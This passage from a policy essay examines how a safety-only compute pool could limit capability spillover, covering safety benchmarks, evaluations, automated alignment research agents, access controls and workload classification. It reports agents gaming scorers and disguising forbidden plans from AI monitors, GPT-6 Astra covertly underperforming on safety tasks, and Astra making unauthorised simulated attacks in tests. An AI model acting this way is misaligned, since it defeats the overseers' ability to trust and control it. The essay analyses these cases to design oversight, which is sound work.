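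Neither side had a comparison that isolated the effect of RLHF. OpenAI had released one model trained on highly rated examples and a later one trained with RLHF, but it may also have changed the data between the two. The critic also cited Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that alarmed users in February 2023, as proof that companies couldn't sell a chatbot without RLHF, but relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney.

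Another commenter saw a tension in Christiano's defence, because if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, its safety benefits would have arrived anyway too. Christiano replied that doing something sooner still matters. That is right, and it suggests measuring both safety and capability gains by how much earlier a result arrives because of the project.

His most general argument applies poorly to a large safety pool. He expected safety research to cause only a small share of capabilities progress, because safety researchers were few and weren't trying to cause it. Under AI Futures Project's scheme, safety research would get far more compute than capabilities research, so it could cause a large share of capabilities progress even if it did so accidentally and inefficiently. The RLHF dispute can't confirm or refute the group's assumption of one-fifth spillover, because it concerns a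 single unusually successful line of work.

### Which safety tests measure capability

Reviewers could rely less on argument if they could measure whether safety research also improves models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to provide such a measure for the tests researchers use to track safety progress. The title is their word for presenting ordinary capability gains as advances in safety. Many of them work at the Center for AI Safety, so their concern closely matches the charity's rule for its own cluster.

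They took 26 chat models and collected their scores on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that best separates the models. This combination captured 70.8% of the variation and gave each model its capability score. They compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means that the order is identical, 0 that the rankings are unrelated, and a negative figure that more capable models tend to be less safe.

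| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving helpful answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, also used in research on supervising AI | 77.7% |
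| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| RMS calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | 20.1% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |

The capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues count anything below 40% as low. By that standard, several well-known safety tests are hard to tell apart from capability tests. A company could raise its ETHICS or TruthfulQA score just by training a bigger model, but sycophancy got worse as models became more capable. Ren and colleagues also found it hard to predict which tests would track capability, so reviewers have reason to ask for each test's correlation with capability.

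The correlations describe differences between models, however, and a reviewer needs to know how a project will change a particular model. Suppose a team trains a model to drop some common misconceptions and its TruthfulQA score rises from 50 to 60. The 81.2% correlation doesn't show that the model has also improved at mathematics. To find out, the team would have to run the mathematics test before and after the training.

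Ren and colleagues give the Brier score as an example. It is another measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, but it also rewards accuracy itself. Across models, its correlation with accuracy is 95.5%, so ranking models by it mostly ranks them by accuracy. It may still work well for comparing two ways of calibrating the same model, when accuracy barely changes.

A low correlation doesn't qualify a project as safety research either. It shows that better models don't automatically do better on the test, but a technique invented to improve the score might still be useful elsewhere. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation also doesn't show that the test is any good. Their sample ranges from very weak models with half a billion weights to much stronger ones with well over a hundred billion, and a correlation across such a wide range might not hold among the leading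 models of 2026. The figures are most useful for rejecting bad arguments, such as the claim that a project must be safety research because it raises a GPQA score.

### Whether to publish interpretability findings

If a safety pool publishes its results, the H3 case also raises the problem of who may read them. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan saw no general answer. They argued that the decision to publish should depend mostly on how easily a piece of work advances alignment compared with how much it could advance capabilities.

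A commenter under *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* doubted that interpretability deserves special caution. The commenter thought researchers should publish a finding unless they have a specific reason to think it will advance capabilities. Some physicists had such a reason when they held back results that could help build a nuclear bomb. Another reader answered that improving a model seems easier than understanding it, and that far more people and money go into improving models. That reader would share work at invitation-only workshops.

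The second reader's point about incentives is strong, and others have noticed it too. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* claimed that far more and better papers had used interpretability for capabilities than for alignment, and could name only one new alignment method that came from interpretability. Work on probes and steering has since added more alignment examples. The imbalance also partly reflects how many more people work on capabilities, so it doesn't show how a typical finding would affect either field.

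Keeping the induction-heads finding secret would have deprived later safety researchers of a result they built on, and stopped outsiders from checking a claim that Olsson and colleagues called preliminary for large models. It is unclear what they should have foreseen in March 2022. They knew that induction heads mattered for in-context learning, but not that somebody would turn the idea into a two-symbol puzzle for testing rivals to the transformer. A rule that covers only specific suspicions would probably have allowed the paper to be published, and that seems the right result, since the later work on those rivals turned out to owe little to it.

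### A ratio of expected gains

Hobbhahn and Chan's comparison can also guide the decision to give a project compute in the first place. A reviewer could calculate

gain ratio = expected safety gain beyond what a more capable model would bring ÷ expected capability gain.

A pool could measure safety gain as the percentage-point drop in how often a model does something harmful, and capability gain as the number of weeks by which the project brings forward ordinary progress, including progress by others who adopt its methods. Subtracting from the safety gain whatever a more capable model would bring anyway closes the loophole that the charity's rule also targets. The pool might then require at least 10 percentage points of safety gain per week of capability gain.

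A project with a tiny expected capability gain gets a huge ratio even if its safety benefit is trivial, and a very large project could pass while speeding up AI by months. The pool would therefore also need a minimum safety gain and a maximum capability gain. Reviewers would have to decide how bad each harm is, since a ten-point reduction in flattery is worth less than a ten-point reduction in sabotage. They should also make the estimates themselves, because applicants would overstate safety gains and understate capability gains. The numbers in the following three proposals are hypothetical.

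A team wants to find the direction for sycophancy in an open model and subtract it. It expects the model to give in to users' mistaken opinions in 15% of test conversations instead of 40%, a gain of 25 points. In Ren and colleagues' data, more capable models were more sycophantic, so there is no reason to think a more capable model would have fixed this anyway. The reviewers see a 5% chance that others will use the work to save two weeks on capabilities, or an expected 0.1 weeks. The ratio of points gained to expected weeks saved is 250, so the project clearly qualifies.

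**Teaching a supervisor more science.** Another team wants to train a model on 100,000 graduate-level science problems, arguing that it needs this knowledge to supervise other AI systems. The team expects the training to reduce wrong answers by 12 points, and the reviewers expect it to bring general capabilities forward by eight weeks. But eight weeks of ordinary progress also reduces wrong answers by about 12 points, so the training adds no safety gain beyond that progress and the project fails review. The team could apply again with an experiment that tests ways for the supervisor to catch the errors of a model that knows more, without teaching the supervisor new science.

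**Using internal signals as rewards.** A third team wants to repeat Prasad and colleagues' experiment on a much larger model. It expects false claims to fall by 20 points with no change on general benchmarks, and both reviewers accept that estimate. One reviewer sees a 5% chance that the work will bring capabilities forward by ten weeks, because the method is already public. That is an expected speedup of half a week, which gives a ratio of 40 points per week. The other puts the chance at 40%, because a company that learned the method works on a large model would quickly try it on other tasks. That is an expected speedup of four weeks, and the resulting ratio of 5 is too low.

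The reviewers disagree about what other people will do with the result, and more benchmark scores wouldn't settle that. Testing the method on another task would be the capabilities research they want to avoid. They could instead approve a smaller project in which the probes trigger corrections in the large model without further training. In Prasad and colleagues' experiment, this achieved about 31 of the 58 points. The smaller project would sacrifice nearly half of the expected benefit, but it would keep the company from learning whether the training method works on a large model.

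## Whether evaluations and automated researchers also serve capability work

A finding helps capabilities research only after somebody works out how to apply it, as Fu and colleagues did when they turned the induction-head puzzle into a new kind of layer. People can reuse a tool more directly. If a safety team builds a hard programming test, or an AI agent that runs experiments by itself, a capabilities team could start using it right away, even if the safety team's own results were harmless.

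### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. It consists of a task, an environment (the files, software and machines the model may use), a scorer that grades the result, and elicitation. Elicitation is everything testers do to bring out a model's full ability, such as writing better prompts, adding tools or training the model further.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company runs on every model it releases. Claude, the company's model, receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible.

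| Part | In the training-code test | How a capabilities team could reuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Speed up this training code | Add it to a collection of similar tasks and train a model on them |
| Environment | A place to rewrite, run and time the code | Run other engineering tasks there |
| Scorer | A timer and a set of correctness checks | Reward the model for each speedup |
| Elicitation | The instructions, tools and time the model gets | Copy whatever works into a product |

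In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it run about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it run 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that these figures don't mean it can train its real models 52 times faster, because the speedup depends heavily on how slow the starting code was. Comparing the models with each other is more informative, since they all start from the same code.

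A safety-only pool should clearly allow this test. A company needs to know when its models can do AI research without people, and some companies are approaching levels that worry them. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. But the test would also make a good training exercise. Reinforcement learning needs a grader that is fast, takes little compute and gives results that are hard to dispute, and a timer with correctness checks meets all three requirements. Anthropic presents the exercise only as a test, but a developer could train on it unchanged.

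A model trained on a single task would learn little beyond tricks that work on one program. Developers need thousands of varied tasks for training, so a safety team that writes software to generate tasks poses a greater risk of aiding capability work than one that writes a single test.

Researchers have already gone from testing agents' AI research skills to training them. *PostTrainBench* (2026), which appeared in March, tests whether agents can do post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. An agent gets a raw model, a benchmark and ten hours on one H100, and has to raise the model's score. The best agent averaged 23.2%, against 51.1% for the developers' own post-trained versions of the models. The benchmark was intended to help people track the automation of AI research and study its risks. Eight months later, *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training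 with RSI-Dojo* (2026) described a way to produce many such tasks and record agents' attempts at them, so that a model can learn post-training from the records.

Agents were improving at these tasks anyway. *TrainExplorer* (2026), also from November, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.5% when it post-trained one of the raw models, compared with 44.8% for the developer's own version. This result covers only that model, so it isn't directly comparable with the March average.

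Elicitation can help capability work even when no model is trained. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work. Epoch AI finds that on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, the scaffold affects the score as much as the model's ability does. Safety testers have good reason to build the best scaffold they can, because a poor one might make a dangerous model look harmless. A company that sells a programming assistant would want the same scaffold.

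### How test problems reach training data

SWE-bench Verified also shows what can happen to a test once it is public. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and has to write a fix. The scorer then runs tests that are hidden from the model. The fix must pass the tests that the old code failed without breaking the ones that already passed.

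OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of the benchmark. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem to test what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for at least some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID number. OpenAI also found signs that models do better on problems they have seen before. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the bug report never mentioned, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes.

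The audit is strong evidence that public test problems end up in training data, probably unintentionally, but much weaker evidence that tests speed up capabilities research. Five hundred bug fixes add very little to training data that already includes the projects they came from. The main harm was that scores could rise without models becoming better programmers. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. According to OpenAI, the best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and the company has since audited that benchmark too.

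Leaks from a safety test could do more harm. If a model was trained on a leaked test for deception, it may pass without being any more honest, and its developer may release it because of that result.

### The pool needs the models it most has to guard

Testers learn little about the dangerous abilities of a company's newest model unless they test that model. Sometimes they also have to switch off its safeguards, because otherwise they can't tell whether the model lacked an ability or the safeguards blocked it. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra without production safeguards on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute also tested Astra without OpenAI's standard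 safeguards, and that the model carried out unauthorised simulated attacks on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra, released in September, as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed and the first to reach its "Critical" level of cyber ability. A pool for testing such models would have to hold unprotected copies of them, which are what an intruder or a capabilities team would most want. It would also bring together a model, a scorer and many chips, which is everything reinforcement learning requires, so a researcher with access to all three could turn a test into a training run with a short program.

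The company could reduce the risk by keeping the weights on machines outside the pool and letting researchers in the pool only send questions to the model. That is enough to observe its behaviour, but evaluators who want to look inside the model, or train it further to bring out a hidden ability, need the weights. The company could lend the pool a copy for a fixed period, on machines with no outside connection. After the July attack on Hugging Face, these access rules clearly have to bind the agents being tested as well as people.

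### Rules for keeping tests out of training

A pool could hide some tasks from everyone who trains models. If a model's scores rose on the open tasks but not on the hidden ones, auditors would suspect that its developer had trained on the open ones. OpenAI recommends privately written tasks for this reason, but says they take a lot of resources. Hidden tasks are also harder to correct, because fewer people can check them for faults than can check a public test. In the SWE-bench audit, at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected any fix that didn't use a particular function name, even though the bug report never mentioned it.

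Hidden tasks also conflict with a rule that the pool must publish its work, because nobody can repeat an experiment without the tasks. The pool could publish each set of tasks after retiring it, behind a password and with a canary string in every file. Developers who search for this unique piece of text can find the files and remove them from their training data, but it doesn't stop other developers from training on them.

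Another rule would have a separate custodian hold the scorers. Researchers would submit a model or its answers and get back a score, without seeing the correct answers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues used this arrangement in an experiment with AI agents, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, but the agents could still work out correct answers from the scores. An agent would change one answer, leave the rest alone and see whether the score went up, repeating this for the five questions it was least sure of. The researchers found that limiting submissions helped only if the limit was extremely strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

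The custodian could round the scores instead. On a test with 1,000 questions, one answer changes the score by 0.1 percentage points, so rounding to the nearest whole point would usually hide the change. But this would also hinder honest researchers, who often need to know exactly which questions a model got wrong.

Custody also makes it harder to use a scorer for training. If a model answers each of a test's 200 questions ten times, the custodian grades 2,000 answers. A reinforcement learning run with 1,000 steps and 500 attempts per step would need 500,000 grades, so a monthly quota could allow the test but stop the training run. Safety projects that use reinforcement learning would have to ask for a larger quota. A quota would do little to prevent training on tasks like those in the training-code test, because a competent engineer could write another timer and set of checks in a few days.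 Quotas work best when the answers are secret and hard to produce.

The pool could also forbid anyone to train models on transcripts of the tests. A transcript records what a model did at each step, and often its reasoning, so a developer could train the next model on the successful attempts. Wen and colleagues describe their agents' logs as "directly useful as training data for future AARs", meaning automated alignment researchers. The ban would also hinder safety research, since a transcript of a model cheating is good material for training a monitor to recognise cheating. The rule could exempt monitors that only classify what other models do.

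For tests of research skill, the ban on training with transcripts seems the most worthwhile of these rules, because the model's attempts are more useful than the questions. For tests of honesty or deception, keeping the tasks hidden matters more. But evaluators would still talk to their colleagues, and a remark that the model fails long tasks because it loses track of its files could help a product team more than a large set of transcripts.

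### Agents that do safety research

Wen and colleagues gave their agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A small, weak model judges which of two chat replies is better, and makes many mistakes. A larger model then learns from those judgements. The aim is to make the larger model nearly as good as it would have been with correct answers, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The measure of success was

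performance gap recovered = (strong model's score − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's score with correct answers − weak model's score).

If the weak model scored 60 and the strong model could reach 80 with correct answers, a strong model that scored 70 would have recovered half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then shared results and code as they worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 97% at a cost of about $18,000. Some of the difference probably comes from picking the best of many tries, because the agents could submit answers for scoring an unlimited number of times and the people had fewer attempts.

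Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the company deliberately chose a problem with a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack. It also reports that, on other tasks, the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming. The second best recovered 75% in mathematics but made programming worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, they found no significant improvement.

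A larger study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner followed in August 2026. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* covered ten failures that researchers already knew how to measure, including flattery, deception and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair a small open model with 2 to 7 billion weights. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU and sent the new weights to a separate evaluator. It then read its own scores and those of the other four agents, and kept trying for up to 48 hours.

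The evaluator used three to five benchmarks for each failure and measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed. It combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any result is zero, so an agent that made big gains on two benchmarks but none on a third scored zero. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

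The agents reduced all ten failures. Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The improvement also appeared on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each and contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea for each of those failures, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents covered 85% of the distance and the people 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas and each winning method was the best of roughly 150. Another version of the paper has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate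 Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

The repaired models themselves would be of little use to a capabilities team. Their instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by up to 12 points, though never by enough to fail the evaluator's check. That check covered only losses, and the people running a safety-only pool would also want it to flag methods that made a model noticeably better at mathematics or programming.

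### Giving the same agents a different score

Much like the agents in the August study, those in PostTrainBench train a model, look at its score and try again. The PostTrainBench score measures skills such as mathematics and programming rather than deception or flattery. Discussing the April experiment in *Import AI 454*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) expects machines to use this method to improve their own performance on an ever-growing range of tasks.

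A company therefore can't keep an automated researcher away from capabilities research by removing the relevant skill, because safety research uses the same skill. It can instead limit the agent's access. The pool could connect its agents only to approved scorers and cut them off from the internet, which might do little harm to their safety work. When Chen and colleagues removed internet access from agents working on flattery, they detected no loss. Removing the survey of earlier research reduced the distance closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. They ran each version only once, so these results are tentative.

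An isolated agent could still write its own mathematics test and train a model to pass it, so someone would have to check its code. Ren and colleagues found that TruthfulQA closely tracks general ability, and the pool would also have to avoid scorers that do this.

Isolation doesn't contain what people learn from running the agents. Wen and colleagues found that their agents did much better when each began with a different, vague suggestion, and worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow. These lessons could help anyone who runs research agents on a problem with a clear score. Their code is public. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes a similar agent, built to repair safety failures, whose code is also public. The Institute for Progress cites the 97% result as evidence that companies are moving towards automated AI research in general.

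Any method that trains a strong model well without correct answers would be valuable in fields where correct answers are scarce, such as planning research. Anthropic hopes to use such methods to train agents to judge work that is hard to score. These agents would help alignment research, but they could also judge capabilities research.

A company could limit this spillover by running the pool's agents on software it already uses elsewhere and refusing projects whose main aim is to build better research agents. A ban on training with transcripts should also cover the agents' logs. Safety researchers would have to work with tools designed for other purposes, and some projects would go more slowly.

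### Reviewing jobs that agents submit

Chen and colleagues' agents produced 1,601 methods, which would take one reviewer more than 13 working weeks to check at 20 minutes each. A limit on job size wouldn't help, because half an hour on one H200 at 40% efficiency uses about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly 1/14,000 of the smallest run that needs approval under MIRI's agreement. Code reviewers face the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck now that Claude writes most of the company's code.

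The study handled this by requiring agents to get approval before training. Each agent had to submit its code and a short paper describing its method, data and settings, without results. One AI monitor read the code for banned shortcuts, such as training on test questions or copying a stronger model. Another compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if they differed or if the paper left out an important detail. Approval covered only that exact code, so an agent that changed a line had to apply again. Few human researchers have to document their experiments this thoroughly. A safety-only pool could add a check to this process for methods likely to improve general capabilities.

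Some agents tried to get around the reviewer. A later search of all the records found cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had just rerun the same method, hoping for a luckier score. But ten made training data that copied the format of a test, and eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan. One planned to vary its wording until it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern". None of the disguised plans reached the top three for the failure it addressed. The true rate of cheating could be higher, because the monitors used the same model as the agents and may have had the same blind spots. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

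Human reviewers could focus on what leaves the pool. Of the 1,601 methods, the researchers selected only ten for the main tests. A company could let monitors approve the small experiments and have reviewers study a method closely only when someone wants to publish it or use it in a product. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the rest. This would guard against spillover more than diversion, since an agent could waste a lot of chip time on work that never leaves the pool.

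Someone also has to be responsible for the agents. At the Center for AI Safety, a project's lead may add four collaborators without asking. Under a rule like this, written for people, one researcher could start a thousand agents from a single login. Each agent should have its own account and budget, and a named person who loses access if the agent breaks the rules.

### Whether automation helps safety more than capabilities

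The first argument for letting agents use the pool is that safety researchers are scarce. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* estimates that about 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about six times as many by 2025, still a small part of the field. Agents are also much less expensive. In the August study, an agent cost roughly $4 an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150. Companies will use agents for capabilities research whatever the pool's rules are, so banning agents from the pool would mostly slow down safety researchers.

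Early evidence suggests that agents can also help with large models. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. But Sonnet had been working to improve the score on that same audit, so the result probably overstates how well its method works. If agents can do this work cheaply, a company may use the savings to release its next model sooner.

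The case against is that agents improve fastest where they get quick and reliable scores, and capabilities research has more of those. The training-code test, for example, needs only a timer. Chen and colleagues note that some serious alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so researchers could test far fewer ideas. They worry that this will make alignment improve more slowly than capabilities.

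Some safety questions can't be scored reliably. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses tasks that lack clear criteria and on which people's judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding whether a set of test results proves that a new model is safe. An agent that learned from human judgements would repeat human errors, and according to the paper, the agent's mistakes would probably be harder to spot than a person's. A company could then accept a convincing but false argument that a model is safe, even if no agent had tried to deceive it.

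The balance therefore depends on how much of the pool's work can be scored reliably. For failures like flattery, where researchers have several independent tests and can hide one from the agents, the August study is good evidence that automation helps safety. It is much weaker evidence for the open-ended problems, and a pool that relied on agents might shift towards whatever work was easiest to measure.

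Agents may also work less hard on safety than on capabilities. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did less than it could on safety research without disclosing it. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, the company gave Astra pairs of programming tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the task looked like safety research and 16% when it looked like capabilities research. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

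OpenAI found no evidence of a deliberate strategy. It thinks the most likely explanation is too much caution, since safety research often involves suspicious-looking requests, such as training a model to evade a monitor. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that instructions to be careful widened the gap by 50%. A team using Astra in a safety-only pool might therefore get more done by describing its project as capabilities research. An auditor reading the job descriptions would then have to work out that the team had followed the rules.

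## What access controls, job records and hardware can show

Written job descriptions can mislead an auditor even when nobody lies. A cluster's automatic records are more dependable, but how far an auditor can rely on them depends on who might be cheating. A researcher who diverts hours from a safety project controls only the programs on one account, and the company's administrators can catch the diversion with ordinary tools. A company that wants to divert its own pool's hours also controls the machines, the logs and the administrators, so an outside auditor needs evidence that the company couldn't have made up.

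### The layers of access control

A shared cluster could put several checks in the way of the researcher who diverted 10,000 GPU-hours to training on programming exercises.

The cluster's operator first has to verify who is requesting access. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines how cloud computing providers could help governments enforce AI rules. These providers already collect names, payment details and device identifiers, though customers can fake much of this. Heim and colleagues think rigorous identity checks are feasible because few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model. Verifying identity is mainly a problem for pools that admit outsiders, since a company already knows its own employees.

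Wybitul (2025) argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* for similar checks on chatbot users. A question about viral proteins can be harmless or harmful depending on who asks it and why. Anyone can invent a good reason, but a confirmed post at a research institute is harder to invent. Such checks help a safety pool only partly, because the researcher in the example really did work on safety, and administrators can't learn from credentials what someone is currently doing.

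Besides tying each account to a project, administrators could let the project read only the datasets in its approved proposal. The researcher would then have had to request the programming exercises or bring them in from outside, and either step would leave a record.

Administrators can control access to models in the same way, by encrypting the weights and giving the key only to approved projects. The interpretability team needs the company's newest model, so it would get the key, but a program that can load weights can usually train them too. A separate permission to save new weights would help, because a training job normally ends with a new version of the model, while a search for an internal pattern produces charts and small classifiers.

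Requiring a reviewer's approval for any job above 1,000 GPU-hours would add another check. The diverted job was ten times that size, so it would have needed approval.

The cluster can also hold outgoing files until someone approves them. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes, while a long paper with charts takes a few megabytes. Heim and colleagues report that computing firms already meter the data that enters and leaves their clusters. A rule that held every file above one gigabyte would stop a full copy of the model and delay almost no papers. But it would let through the team's report on the guess pattern, which led to spillover in the earlier example.

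The cluster needs records that users can't alter. Administrators can write the log to a machine on which researchers have no accounts. To guard against tampering by administrators too, the cluster can compute a hash of each entry, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. Each new entry includes the hash of the previous one, and an outside auditor receives the latest hash every hour. The auditor can then detect later changes to earlier entries.

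*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to a whole data centre. The cluster would connect to the outside world only through monitored gateways, where devices hash everything that passes. The company keeps the data and the auditor receives only the hashes. If the auditor later asks about a particular hash, the company must send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the auditor. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of finding at least one false record, however many records there were.

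The design has not been built, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration device in a few months. It depends on physical monitoring to ensure that no cable or radio bypasses the gateways, and it leaves regulators to decide which declared jobs are allowed.

### One job's record

The following record is a made-up entry for the diverted job. According to Heim and colleagues, computing firms already collect the booking details for billing, and power and network readings for maintenance. The firms don't normally inspect customers' code or data, but a company that runs its own pool could record both.

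| Field | Entry | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Person and account | One of the four researchers | Diversion: whom to ask |
| Project and purpose | Find the pattern behind guesses | Diversion: a claim to compare with the job |
| Chips and time | 200 A100s for 50 hours | Diversion: how much is at stake |
| Type of job, from measurements | Training | Diversion: the proposal described no large training job |
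| Model loaded | Hash of the company's newest model | Diversion: whether the project had permission |
| Code and data | Hashes of a training program and a new dataset | Diversion: which files to open |
| Files saved | New weights, 140 gigabytes | Diversion: an unexpected product |
| Files taken out | None so far | Spillover: what left the pool |
| People who opened the results | Two members of a product team | Both: who may have gained |

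The new weights should make an auditor suspicious. The auditor can then use the dataset's hash to find the programming exercises, if the company has kept them.

The evidence of spillover is much weaker. Suppose the researchers did only the work they promised, and the log shows that eleven people from the team training the next model opened their report. Colleagues routinely read each other's reports, and the log can't show whether any of the eleven used what they read. Someone could also pass on the finding in conversation, which the log wouldn't record. The company could bar capabilities staff from reading the pool's reports, but then the people who build its models would not learn how to make them safer.

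### Telling training from other work

The job type in the record comes from workload classification, which means inferring what a machine is doing from measurements such as power use and network traffic. Heim and colleagues describe how a computing firm could do this in four steps.

1. List the hardware setups that are large enough to train a frontier model efficiently. Most firms would have only a few.
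2. Run known jobs on each setup, or simulate them, and record the measurements.
3. Use the recordings to set thresholds or train a classifier, then test how well it works.
4. When a customer uses one of these setups, verify the customer's identity, ask what the job is, compare the answer with the automatic classification, and investigate if the result is unclear.

The manager of a safety pool would have to include much smaller setups, because 200 chips were enough for the diverted job.

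Classification works because training leaves a physical trace. When a model answers questions, the chips run only a forward pass, which turns the input into an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. The chips then update the weights. This step mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so power draw briefly dips.

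Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that reached 95% accuracy on records from a university cluster, but warn that real data centres are more varied. The cluster's researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate could be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

In April 2026, Ansari wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that nobody had systematically tested these classifiers against people trying to fool them. Two studies have since done so. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Once a second, it logged nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Its classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the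 runs that weren't training.

They then spent five rounds disguising training jobs and improving the classifier to detect them. Against families of disguise it had never seen, the classifier was right 92.2% of the time on average, but only 43% to 87% on the hardest jobs. These results assume that nobody can falsify the readings. That is reasonable if the suspect is a researcher on someone else's cluster, but a company that owns the chips also controls the software that reports the readings. To address this weakness, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) proposes timing a chip's responses to test computations, which slow down when the chip is busy with other work.

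In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of an H200 and measured the current ten million times a second, instead of using the chip's own readings. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. It detected three of four kinds of disguised training at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, or at least 98% with an extra rule designed for that case. They tested only one chip, and an auditor would need access to the building to install such probes.

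A determined user can therefore sometimes disguise a job, but the disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut training speed by 28% to 69%. A job that normally takes 10,000 GPU-hours would then need roughly 14,000 to 33,000, and the extra hours would be harder to explain.

False alarms would take up much of an auditor's time. Suppose users declare that 1,000 of a pool's jobs each month involve no training, and ten of those declarations are false. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the classifier would flag all or nearly all of the ten, along with about 30 jobs that were declared correctly. About 40 investigations a month is manageable, but the company should not punish anyone because of an alarm alone.

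Safety pools often allow training, so identifying a job as training doesn't show whether it belongs in the pool. The automated researchers in Anthropic's August study, for example, trained a model for every method they tested, and a classifier would correctly label all of those jobs as training. Classification is most useful for projects that promised to study a model without changing it.

### Signed statements from the hardware

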